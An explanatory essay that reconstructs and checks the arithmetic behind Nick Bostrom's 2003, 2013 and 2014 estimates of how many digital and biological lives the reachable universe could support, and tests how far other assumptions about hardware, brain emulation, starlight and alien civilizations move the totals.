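# Bostrom's estimates of how many lives and computations the reachable universe could support

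## What the estimates count, and the first version in 2003

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for many years, has several times estimated how much life a civilization from Earth could create if it spread through space. His best-known estimate, from the book *Superintelligence* (2014), is at least 10^58 human lives, a 1 followed by 58 zeros. For comparison, around 100 billion people (10^11) have lived so far. The lives in the estimate would be digital minds running on computers powered by stars. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on the book, gives the equivalent as about 10^85 computer operations.

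The number is a capacity, meaning how many lives the available resources could support if their owners used them fully for that purpose. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, distinguishes this from the number of people who will exist "in expectation", which is calculated by multiplying the number of lives in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. Suppose that full use of the stars has a one-in-a-million chance and that every other future contains nobody. The capacity is still 10^58, but the expected number of lives is 10^52.

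Bostrom means 10^58 as a lower bound on how many lives would be possible, given known physics and no other civilization with a claim on the same stars. Newberry describes Bostrom's figures as deliberately very conservative, which is fair for most of the inputs. But if other civilizations already occupy half the territory, the capacity is halved. The bound also doesn't set a minimum for how many lives there will actually be, so it would still be correct if humanity died out next century.

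With numbers this large, people mostly keep track of the exponent. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^58 is a thousand times 10^55. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them, so the arithmetic below is easy to check by hand. Several of the inputs are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so only the exponent of the answer is meaningful, and even that is approximate.

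### Reach, power and computation

The cosmic endowment is Bostrom's term for the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a galaxy is far enough away, a light signal that leaves Earth today will never get there, because the distance still to cover grows too fast. Astronomers call the limit of what such a signal can reach the cosmic event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines it as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe, and places it at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light from galaxies at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength on the way here. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, lie beyond this horizon, so nothing we send now will reach them,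 even though we can see them as they once were.

Spacecraft travel more slowly than light, so they can reach only part of the region inside the event horizon. This part is the reachable universe, and its size depends on how fast the spacecraft travel.

To use a star, a civilization has to collect its light. The standard proposal is the Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might take a planet apart and surround its star with the material. Despite the name, Dyson had in mind a swarm of many small objects in orbit, each collecting a little of the light. He soon clarified that "a solid shell or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible", as *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) recounts. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains that a single rigid object would drift out of position under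 gravity and radiation pressure, and would buckle. A swarm avoids both problems, and its first collectors can power the manufacture of the next ones.

None of this is close to current engineering. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), Dyson set practicality aside and asked only whether well-established physical law permits such a thing. Bostrom follows much the same rule in his estimates, but he also prefers technologies that someone has at least sketched.

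The collected energy then powers computing. The estimates count operations, or basic computational steps, either per second or in total over all time. Part of this computing is erasing information, and erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. It is about 110 times lower at 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the faint microwave radiation that fills space, so the same energy could erase about 110 times as many bits.

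The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erases nothing could in principle avoid it. An article in Scientific American describes how such a machine could copy out its result and then run backwards to its starting state, without having to dissipate any energy. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly, so the number of operations a star's energy could support depends heavily on the hardware assumed.

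The last idea is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain in enough detail to reproduce its mental life. Dividing the available computing power by the operations per second that one emulation needs gives the number of emulations it could run. These would count as human lives if thought and experience depend on the pattern of processing in a brain, regardless of the material that carries it out. If experience requires living tissue, the emulations would experience nothing.

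### The calculation in "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom published his first estimate in 2003 in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, in a paper called "Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development". Stars are burning now, and their light disperses into empty space without sustaining anyone. Each year that humanity delays colonizing them, they burn fuel that could have supported people, and Bostrom tried to estimate how many.

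He limited the question to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. It holds only a small part of what a civilization could colonize, but it was big enough for his purpose. He put the number of stars in it at 10^13. For the computing power that a civilization could get out of one star he took 10^42 operations per second, a number based on a design by the programmer Robert Bradbury. For a human brain he used 10^17 operations per second, adding that a convincing environment for the simulated person would not cost much more. Then:

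10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star = 10^55 operations per second

10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations per second per mind = 10^38 minds

That is 10^38 minds running at the same time. Bostrom then uses this population to calculate the loss from delaying colonization. If a life lasts a century, a supercluster with room for 10^38 minds supports 10^38 lives per century. If colonization starts a century late, the civilization also reaches full size a century late, but the stars still burn out at the same time. It therefore has one century less at full size, which means 10^38 fewer lives. A century is a little over 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

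The "lost" lives in this calculation are those of people who would have existed and now will not, so no one dies. Whether this is a loss in any sense that should trouble us is an ethical question outside the calculation.

Bostrom also gave a version for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. He assumed that an average star could sustain 10^10 biological humans, slightly more than the Earth's present population. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives.

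The two versions differ by a factor of 10^15, entirely because of the number of minds per star. A star that powers 10^42 operations per second can run 10^25 emulations at 10^17 operations per second each, while in the biological case it supports 10^10 people. Both versions use the same number of stars and the same length of life. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption about digital minds. That assumption hardly matters to the argument about delay, since even the biological estimate of ten trillion lives for each second of delay is beyond anything ordinary policy deals with.

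### The entropy estimate that Bostrom set aside

Bostrom was not the first to put a number on this. In June 2002 the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* held an online symposium on practical cosmology. Mark Walker's notice, *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (2002), lists its first two papers as an early version of "Astronomical Waste" and *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković. Ćirković (2002) estimated what humanity loses by starting late, for the same supercluster Bostrom used, and reached a much larger figure.

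Ćirković based his estimate on thermodynamics rather than on the machines a civilization might build. *Forecast for the next eon* (Ćirković 2004), a longer version of the argument, describes the result as a "rate of loss" of potentially useful information. He assumed that humanity would eventually use the entire supercluster, that no other technological civilization had arisen there, and that colonization would take the same course whenever it began. Under these assumptions, delaying colonization by a century loses a century of starlight. The supercluster shines with the light of at least 10^12 Suns, and at the temperature of the microwave background, a century of that output could support about 5 × 10^70 bits of information processing. Ćirković supposed that a civilization could use a tenth of this, or 5 × 10^69 bits. He divided by 10^23 bits per human being, a measure of complexity he took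 from Dyson, and arrived at about 5 × 10^46 human lifetimes lost per century.

Bostrom cited the result but declined to use it because it assumed that all the wasted entropy could have been put to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. A lower bound should not rest on such a generous assumption. He preferred to count stars and multiply by what an outlined design could do.

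The complaint is a little unfair because Ćirković did apply the factor of one tenth, but its main point seems right. Even a tenth of the theoretical maximum at 2.73 kelvin is far beyond any proposed design. To radiate the Sun's full output as heat at that temperature, a sphere would need a radius of about a third of a light-year, even ignoring the background radiation warming it from outside.

There is also a problem with units, which accounts for most of the gap between 10^46 and 10^38. Dyson's 10^23 bits is the entropy that a human body, giving off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, produces in one moment of consciousness, which he took to last about a second. Ćirković used this per-second figure for a whole lifetime. A century contains about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so on Dyson's figure a hundred-year life takes about 3 × 10^32 bits, and 5 × 10^69 bits would support roughly 2 × 10^37 such lives,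 which is within a factor of ten of Bostrom's 10^38.

The estimates are close partly by coincidence, since Ćirković based his on the metabolism of an entire body at the thermodynamic limit, while Bostrom based his on the computation in a brain on particular hardware. Still, the correction removes the apparent gap of eight orders of magnitude between their figures for the same supercluster. The original 5 × 10^46 is quite reasonable as a count of "observer-moments", short stretches of experience, rather than lives. Elsewhere in the paper, Ćirković says a civilization should maximize observer-moments. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a later reply to a critic of space settlement, still uses the larger figure. It describes the loss as "likely on the order of" 10^46 lives, with Bostrom's 10^38 as the conservative alternative.

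### Rates and totals

Every figure from 2002 and 2003 is a rate, given in lives per century of delay or per second. The 10^58 in *Superintelligence* is the total number of lives that the resources could ever support. It also covers the whole reachable universe instead of one supercluster. Because of these differences, the gap between 10^38 and 10^58 does not mean that Bostrom raised his estimate by twenty orders of magnitude.

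A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, or 10^8 centuries. If the Virgo Supercluster supports 10^38 lives in each of those centuries, the total is roughly 10^46 lives. Ćirković's result happens to be the same power of ten, but his was per century. Adding up lives over time therefore accounts for eight of the twenty orders of magnitude between the 2003 and 2014 figures. The other twelve come from a far larger region and different assumptions about hardware.

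On these numbers, a year's delay loses 10^36 lives, which is enormous but only one ten-billionth of the supercluster's total. An entry on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Astronomical waste*, gives this gap as the reason a utilitarian should care more about the risk of never colonizing space than about when colonization starts. Bostrom had drawn the same conclusion in his 2003 paper, although its most quoted numbers are all about the losses from delay.

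## How the 2013 and 2014 figures are calculated

Ten years after "Astronomical Waste", which gave rates of loss, Bostrom published totals. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives 10^16 human lives if humanity never leaves Earth, 10^34 years of life for biological humans spread through the reachable universe, and 10^54 years of life for emulations. *Superintelligence* (2014) gives 10^58 lives. Neither work shows all of its arithmetic, so some of the steps from the inputs to the totals have to be reconstructed. Most of the paper's inputs are in two endnotes, and the book's are in a box in the sixth chapter and the notes at the back.

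### The 2013 totals

The Earth-only figure is the simplest. Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit the assumption that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and supposes that a billion people, about an eighth of today's population, could live on it sustainably:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

For the larger totals he needs a number of stars, which he gets by estimating how much matter lies within reach. The endnote puts the greatest reachable distance at 4.74 gigaparsecs. A gigaparsec is about 3.26 billion light-years, and the distance is "comoving", meaning that it uses the positions of galaxies today and leaves out the later stretching of space. Only something moving at the speed of light could get that far. A sphere of this radius has a volume of about 1.3 × 10^79 cubic metres. The endnote gives the density of ordinary matter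 (what physicists call baryonic matter, as opposed to dark matter) as 4.55 × 10^-28 kilograms per cubic metre:

1.3 × 10^79 m³ × 4.55 × 10^-28 kg/m³ = 6 × 10^51 kg

The next input is a "luminosity ratio of stars" of about 100, which Bostrom doesn't explain. It is most likely a mass-to-light ratio, with 100 Suns' worth of matter for every Sun's worth of starlight. On that reading, dividing by 100 and then by the mass of the Sun (2 × 10^30 kg) gives the number of Sun-like stars:

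6 × 10^51 kg ÷ 100 ÷ (2 × 10^30 kg) = 3 × 10^19 stars

The reading seems right because both of the paper's totals then come out correctly. For biological humans, Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years:

3 × 10^19 stars ÷ 1,000 × 10^9 people × 10^9 years = 3 × 10^34 years of life

For emulations, Bostrom reuses his 2003 figures of 10^42 operations per second from each star and 10^17 for each brain. He also assumes that stars last 5 billion years on average and that no new ones form.

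3 × 10^19 stars × 10^42 operations per second ÷ 10^17 per mind = 3 × 10^44 minds

3 × 10^44 minds × 5 × 10^9 years = 1.5 × 10^54 years of life

The 3 × 10^44 minds running at once are three million times the 10^38 in the 2003 paper only because the estimate uses three million times as many stars as Bostrom counted in the Virgo Supercluster. At a hundred years per life, the total is 1.5 × 10^52 lives, which the 2013 paper rounds to 10^52. This figure is comparable to the book's 10^58 because both are in lives, while the better-known 10^54 is in years.

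### The 10^71 operations

Next to the 10^54 years of life, Bostrom prints what he presents as the same quantity in computing terms, 10^71 basic operations. His own inputs give a far larger number. Five billion years is about 1.6 × 10^17 seconds, so:

3 × 10^19 stars × 10^42 operations per second × 1.6 × 10^17 seconds = 5 × 10^78 operations

The 10^71 figure probably comes from a unit error. Multiplying 1.5 × 10^54 years of life by 10^17 operations per second gives 1.5 × 10^71, but that treats each year as if it lasted one second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the result should be about 5 × 10^78. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it is hard to see how else the inputs could produce 10^71.

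The slip doesn't affect the number of lives, which depends only on how many minds run at once and for how long. But it makes the increase in operations from the paper's 10^71 to the book's 10^85 look like fourteen orders of magnitude, when the real increase is between six and seven.

### Galaxies within reach of a probe

The 2013 calculation used the limit for light. For *Superintelligence*, Bostrom switched to the distances a spacecraft could cover, which his Future of Humanity Institute colleagues Armstrong and Sandberg had recently calculated in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They studied how hard it would be to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within range. Launchers powered by a Dyson swarm around the Sun would fire each probe directly at its target galaxy. The probe would coast for billions of years, brake with a small rocket, land on an asteroid or planet and start copying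 itself. With a 30-gram payload, all the launches together would need at most six hours of the Sun's energy output.

The probe speeds in "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013) depend on braking, because a probe has to carry the fuel that stops it. The paper uses 50% of the speed of light for fission rockets, 80% for fusion, and 99% for antimatter.

Calculating how far such a probe gets requires accounting for the expansion of space during the trip. A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, because its momentum relative to them halves each time the distances between galaxies double. After one doubling, a probe that left at 50% of the speed of light is moving at about 28%. One that left at 99% is still moving at 96%, because near the speed of light a large loss of momentum reduces speed only slightly. Armstrong and Sandberg solved the equations of motion numerically and found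 that the faster probe gets 3.3 times as far. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach about 36 times as many galaxies.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance (gigaparsecs) | Galaxies within reach | Stars, in *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.24 | 116 million | 6 × 10^18 |
| 80% | 2.33 | 762 million | not given |
| 99% | 4.09 | 4.13 billion | 2 × 10^20 |

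To convert distances into galaxy counts, "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes 1.7 × 10^11 bright galaxies in an observable universe of 1.3 × 10^31 cubic parsecs, or about 13 million per cubic gigaparsec. A sphere with a radius of 4.09 gigaparsecs has a volume of about 287 cubic gigaparsecs, so it would contain about 3.7 billion galaxies. The paper's figure of 4.13 billion is 10% higher, presumably because the inputs were rounded.

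### From galaxies to stars

Bostrom himself converted the galaxy counts to stars. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) repeats the range as 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars and credits it to Armstrong and Sandberg, who counted only galaxies. Dividing the star counts in *Superintelligence* by Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts gives about 5 × 10^10 stars per galaxy at either speed.

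Bostrom's note on this step is confusing. He starts from a "baryon density" of 9.9 × 10^-30 grams per cubic centimetre, measured by WMAP, a NASA satellite that mapped the microwave background. He then assumes that 90% of the mass is gas between galaxies, that stars make up some 15% of the mass of galaxies ("about 80% of baryonic matter"), and that an average star has 0.7 times the mass of the Sun. Taken at face value, these inputs give about 9 × 10^20 stars for the faster probes, more than four times the number in the book.

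The density is the problem. WMAP's 9.9 × 10^-30 is the density of everything in the universe, including dark matter and dark energy. Ordinary matter accounts for about 4.6% of it, and 4.6% of that figure is the 4.55 × 10^-28 kilograms per cubic metre that Bostrom had used in 2013. Suppose he used the correct density again, with a tenth of ordinary matter in galaxies and 80% of that tenth in stars. The sphere for the faster probes has a volume of 8.4 × 10^78 cubic metres, so:

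8.4 × 10^78 m³ × 4.55 × 10^-28 kg/m³ × 0.1 × 0.8 = 3.1 × 10^50 kg of stars

3.1 × 10^50 kg ÷ (0.7 × 2 × 10^30 kg) = 2.2 × 10^20 stars

The same steps for the slower probes give 6.1 × 10^18 stars. Both results agree with the book, so the mistake is probably in how the note describes the density, and the star counts don't need correcting.

Bostrom's figures are on the low side. Armstrong and Sandberg mention in passing that the visible universe has about 5 × 10^22 stars, or some 3 × 10^11 for each bright galaxy. If Bostrom had used that ratio, his star count would have been six times as high.

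### Biological lives in the 2014 box

*Superintelligence* also includes a biological estimate. Bostrom now assumes that 10% of stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and again assumes that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. That gives 10^16 lives per planet, the same as his 2013 figure for Earth.

2 × 10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^16 lives per planet = 2 × 10^35 lives

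The book rounds this to 10^35. The 2013 paper's figure, converted from years to lives, was about 3 × 10^32, so the unrounded estimate rose by a factor of nearly 700. A factor of 7 comes from the number of stars, and the other factor of 100 comes from the share of them with a usable planet, which went from one in a thousand to one in ten. Bostrom calls the new share a crude estimate. He points to a prediction that a third of stars broadly like the Sun have a rocky planet at a suitable distance. Such stars make up 22.7% of those in our neighbourhood, so 7.6% of all stars would have such a planet, and the far more common red dwarfs might add to that.

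Bostrom then argues that 10^35 is much too low. Settlers could take apart uninhabitable planets and build Earth-like ones from the material, or live more densely, which he thinks would raise the number at least a hundredfold. They could also live in O'Neill cylinders instead of on planets. These are hollow habitats that spin to simulate gravity, proposed by the physicist Gerard O'Neill in the 1970s. With them, Bostrom raises the total to "perhaps" 10^43 lives.

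Bostrom doesn't derive the figure of 10^43 lives, which works out to 5 × 10^22 lives for each of 2 × 10^20 stars. If people lived there for as long as the stars shine, which the book takes to be 10^18 seconds, each star would need to support about 1.6 × 10^14 people at a time, or about 20,000 times Earth's population. A star like the Sun could supply each of them with more than two trillion watts, so the practical limits would be building material and getting rid of heat rather than energy.

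### The digital estimate

The 10^58 comes from the last part of the box, where Bostrom allows for digital minds. He starts with a Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun, which he says would generate 10^26 watts. (The Sun's full output is nearly four times that.) In 2003 and 2013 he had relied on Bradbury's design for the computing power this energy could buy, but here he uses the Landauer limit. He assumes hardware at roughly room temperature (300 kelvin), where the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit:

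10^26 watts ÷ (2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit) = 3.5 × 10^46 bits per second

The book gives this as approximately 10^47, which is closer to what the Sun's full output would allow. It counts each erased bit as one operation. The remaining steps, with the number of stars that probes could reach at 99% of the speed of light, are:

2 × 10^20 stars × 10^47 operations per second = 2 × 10^67 operations per second

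2 × 10^67 operations per second × 10^18 seconds = 2 × 10^85 operations

The 10^18 seconds is how long Bostrom says a typical star keeps up its brightness. The book prints the two results as 10^67 and 10^85, dropping the leading 2 from each. For scale, Bostrom compares the second result with the 10^31 to 10^44 operations he had estimated earlier in the book for simulating every nerve cell that has ever fired in the history of life on Earth. Even at the top of that range, 10^85 operations would be enough to repeat the simulation 10^41 times.

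Finally, he converts operations into lives. He takes 10^18 operations per second as a typical estimate for running one emulation, and assumes each emulation lives for 100 subjective years, as the emulated person experiences them. Running the emulation faster would use the same number of operations in less time. A century is 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so a life takes about 3 × 10^27 operations, which appears in the book as "some 10^27".

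10^85 operations ÷ 10^27 operations per life = 10^58 lives

Without the intermediate rounding, the answer is (2 × 10^85) ÷ (3.2 × 10^27), or about 6 × 10^57. This is slightly below the stated "at least 10^58", but a factor of 1.6 is negligible in an estimate this rough. The choice of speed matters more. Bostrom gives star counts for two speeds but uses only the larger count to calculate the total. The smaller count would give about 2 × 10^56.

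The box closes with a much-quoted image in which a single teardrop of joy stands for all the happiness in one of these lives. The tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. This is correct if each tear has a volume of about 0.4 microlitres. Real tears are much bigger, so the image is, if anything, an understatement.

### Why the total rose from 10^52 to 10^58

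Both calculations multiply the number of stars by the computing power per star and the time available, then divide by the amount of computation one life requires. Because they share this structure, it is easy to see where the increase came from.

| Input | 2013 | 2014 | Effect on the number of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 | about 7 times more |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^47 | 100,000 times more |
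| Time the stars shine | 5 billion years | 10^18 seconds (32 billion years) | about 6 times more |
| Operations per second per emulation | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10 times fewer |
| Lives before rounding | 1.5 × 10^52 | 6 × 10^57 | about 400,000 times more |
| Lives as printed | 10^52 | 10^58 | 1,000,000 times more |

Rounding accounts for the difference between the last two rows, since Bostrom rounded down in 2013 and up in 2014.

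The number of stars went up from 2013 to 2014 even though the region got smaller. A probe at 99% of the speed of light can reach only 64% of the volume that light can reach. But in 2013 Bostrom had in effect assumed that 1% of ordinary matter was in stars as heavy as the Sun, and in 2014 he assumed that 8% was in stars only 0.7 times as heavy. That gives eleven times as many stars in the same volume, which more than offsets the smaller region.

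More efficient hardware accounts for most of the increase, because the stars' longer lifetime and the greater computation assumed per brain nearly cancel out. At Bradbury's 10^42 operations per second, a computer running on the Sun's full output would use about 4 × 10^-16 joules per operation, some 130,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. In 2014 Bostrom assumed computers that operate almost at the limit, reasoning that nanomechanical designs could get close to it. Each star could therefore run 100,000 times as many operations on the same power output.

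## How far different assumptions move the total

The table starts from Bostrom's 2014 total of 10^58 lives and changes one input at a time. Some rows are alternatives to each other, so multiplying them all together would make no sense.

| Change to the 2014 calculation | Effect on the number of lives |
|---|---|
| Chips as efficient as those of 2025 | about 10^7 times fewer |
| Bradbury's design | 10^5 times fewer |
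| Ten erased bits per operation instead of one | 10 times fewer |
| Computers at 2.7 kelvin instead of 300 | about 100 times more |
| Computers at the lowest temperature the universe will reach | up to 10^32 times more |
| 10^15 operations per second per mind | 1,000 times more |
| 10^25 operations per second per mind | 10^7 times fewer |
| Typical stars instead of Sun-like ones | about 3 times fewer |
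| Starlight lost before anyone arrives | about 4 times fewer |
| Other civilizations holding most of the region | 100 to 40,000 times fewer |

### Computation per star

The 10^42 operations per second in the 2003 and 2013 estimates come from a design that Robert Bradbury called a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls. Computers surround a star in a series of shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. In his 2003 paper on whether we live in a simulation, Bostrom describes the figure as a rough estimate for a computer with about the mass of a large planet.

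*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds "little to no advantage" for computing in nesting Dyson spheres. At the Landauer limit, how much computing a star can power depends on the temperature of the outermost surface, where the heat is radiated away, so one shell at that temperature can do as much as several.

Assumptions about hardware change the total far more. Bostrom's 2014 figure of 10^47 operations per second assumes the Landauer limit at room temperature. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, get about the same figure for computation at 290 kelvin around a Sun-like star. A forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, repeats the calculation at 2.73 kelvin and gets 1.5 × 10^49.

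Those two extra orders of magnitude require a much larger sphere, because the heat a surface gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A sphere that runs ten times colder needs 10,000 times the area to shed the same starlight, and going from 300 kelvin to 2.73 takes about 150 million times the area. Wright describes size as bringing "strongly diminishing returns". A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly an Earth's mass of material, and on the same basis the cold shell would weigh more than a thousand Suns. With limited material, small, hot spheres are the better choice. At 1,000 kelvin, a star still supports about 30% as many operations as at 300.

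It is also worth asking how much of the total depends on near-perfect hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the chips of the time at about 10^13 floating-point operations per joule. (A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition.) A civilization that never improved on those chips would get about 4 × 10^39 operations per second from a star like the Sun. With Bostrom's other inputs unchanged:

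2 × 10^20 stars × 4 × 10^39 operations per second × 10^18 seconds ÷ (3 × 10^27 operations per life) = 3 × 10^50 lives

Forethought also assumes that each floating-point operation erases about ten bits. Bostrom assumes one erased bit per operation, which makes his total ten times too high if his figure for the brain is in floating-point operations.

### Reversible computers and a colder universe

A computer that rarely erased anything could far exceed 10^47 operations per second, but it could not avoid erasure completely. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that a computer still has to prepare blank memory and correct errors, and both use energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) also counts resetting memory among the unavoidable losses. If a machine erased one bit for every million operations, each star would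 support a million times as many operations. Nobody knows how low that ratio could go, so it is hard to say how much reversible computing could raise the total.

Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the total is finite. They say a conscious system has to observe its surroundings and, because its memory is limited, erase what it no longer needs. Both use energy, and a civilization can only ever collect a finite amount of it, whether or not the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

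Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* puts a number on the ceiling. They imagine machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, converting all the matter they meet into radiation and beaming it home. Expansion weakens the beams and prevents the most distant ones from ever arriving, but about 3.5 × 10^67 joules gets back. The civilization then computes at the lowest temperature the universe will ever offer. In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, space never gets colder than about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, because the cosmic horizon itself gives off faint radiation. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes about 2.6 × 10^-53 joules:

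3.5 × 10^67 joules ÷ (2.6 × 10^-53 joules per bit) = 1.35 × 10^120 bits

The ceiling of 10^120 operations is 35 orders of magnitude above Bostrom's 10^85. The difference in assumed temperature accounts for 32 of them, and most of the rest comes from using the energy in matter itself instead of starlight. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the ceiling is for a single observer who gathers everything in one place, while Bostrom's settlers never need to report back. *Computational capacity of the universe* also gives a figure of 10^120, but it is unrelated to this ceiling and refers to the most operations that the universe can have performed since the Big Bang.

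Because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilization might be able to compute more by saving its energy until the universe cools. "That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" suggests that we may see no aliens because they are dormant until then. The background radiation will reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule will erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does against today's background of about 3 kelvin. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth alone would eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

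To get the full multiplier, a civilization would have to compute near 10^-30 kelvin, where one the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 kelvin more realistic. At that temperature, a supercluster could run on the power of one large present-day power station for 6 × 10^44 years and erase 10^93 bits, about 10^8 times Bostrom's total for the entire reachable universe. This assumes that matter lasts that long. If protons decay after 10^33 years, the civilization would have to use its energy faster and at a higher temperature, and could erase only about 10^80 bits.

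Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool before computing. The proposal assumes that a computer has to dump its entropy into the background radiation. But the present universe has many other places to put it, since any two bodies at different temperatures can drive an engine that erases bits and moves the entropy into the colder one. The number of bits they can erase depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background radiation. Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a uniform temperature.

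The reply seems right about timing, but it doesn't show that the large totals are out of reach. A commenter on the Solar System post takes the reply to mean that the same advantage is available without the wait. Bennett and colleagues do doubt whether the gain from a colder background would remain in a more realistic model of the universe, since their own model leaves out the thinning of the radiation and the limits of insulation. The 10^30 is therefore best treated as a possibility that nobody has ruled out, and Bostrom's lower bound doesn't depend on it.

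### Computation per mind

The number of operations per second needed to emulate a brain depends mainly on how much detail the emulation has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimates about 10^18 for a model of neurons sending each other spikes, 10^22 for one that also follows the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, and 10^25 for one that has to track the brain's chemistry. The 2014 total uses the lowest of these estimates. If an emulation has to track chemistry, the total falls from 10^58 lives to 10^51.

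Other estimates are lower. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and most of his methods gave between 10^13 and 10^17. Forethought's estimate of 10^24 operations for everything a person learns in a lifetime also comes to about 10^15 per second, if the learning takes 30 years. The Solar System post multiplies 2.5 × 10^14 synapses by 500 updates per second to get about 10^17, but it uses the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire, and most fire far more slowly.

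Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do the tasks a brain does. A machine could do them by different methods, just as a calculator does arithmetic without imitating a mathematician. So 10^15 operations per second might be enough for a mind that has human abilities but is not an emulation of any human. Using his figure in Bostrom's calculation would give 10^61 lives, but only if such minds count as lives.

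The number of operations a computer performs can't settle whether it produces a conscious mind. That depends on which computation it runs and, on some theories of consciousness, on what the machine is physically like. A computer could use 10^18 operations per second to forecast the weather, and nobody would count the forecast as a person. Krauss and Starkman concede that we don't understand the relation between computational complexity and consciousness.

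The total also depends on what counts as one mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that counting operations avoids the question of where one digital individual ends and another begins, but leaves open what a given number of operations means. One model on one set of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, which could count as one mind or a hundred. Bostrom can get a definite answer by dividing total operations by the number a brain requires only because he assumes that every mind is a separate emulation of a human.

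### Stars, time and neighbours

Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but the 2014 calculation assumes each one has the Sun's output for 10^18 seconds, or about 32 billion years. Dim stars burn for longer, which partly compensates. Sandberg and colleagues take a star's lifetime output to be proportional to its mass, so a star with 0.7 times the Sun's mass gives off about 8.5 × 10^43 joules. Bostrom's 10^47 operations per second for 10^18 seconds would use 2.9 × 10^44 joules, between three and four times as much. But starlight is less than 0.1% of the energy in a star's mass. A civilization that could convert the rest, perhaps by feeding it to black holes, would have about a thousand times more energy to use.

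Much of the starlight would also be gone before settlers arrived. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the edge of the region we can affect at 16.5 billion light-years and says distances in the universe will eventually double every 12 billion years. Half of the region's volume lies in the outermost fifth of its radius, and light leaving now would take about 27 billion years to reach the inner edge of that fifth. Even if every star shone steadily for Bostrom's 32 billion years, settlers travelling at the speed of light, a little faster than real probes would go, would find only about a quarter of the region's starlight still to come.

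Other civilizations could reduce the total available to us much more. Robin Hanson and three colleagues, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), explain humanity's early appearance in the history of the universe by supposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill it and prevent newcomers like us from arising. In their model, such civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. Without competitors, a probe at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4 billion galaxies, so our share would be smaller by a factor of between 100 and 40,000. The model depends on a contested interpretation of our early arrival, and if we are alone there is no reduction. If we are not alone, the other civilizations might fill their galaxies with happy lives of their own, in which case our smaller share would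 not be a loss for the universe as a whole.

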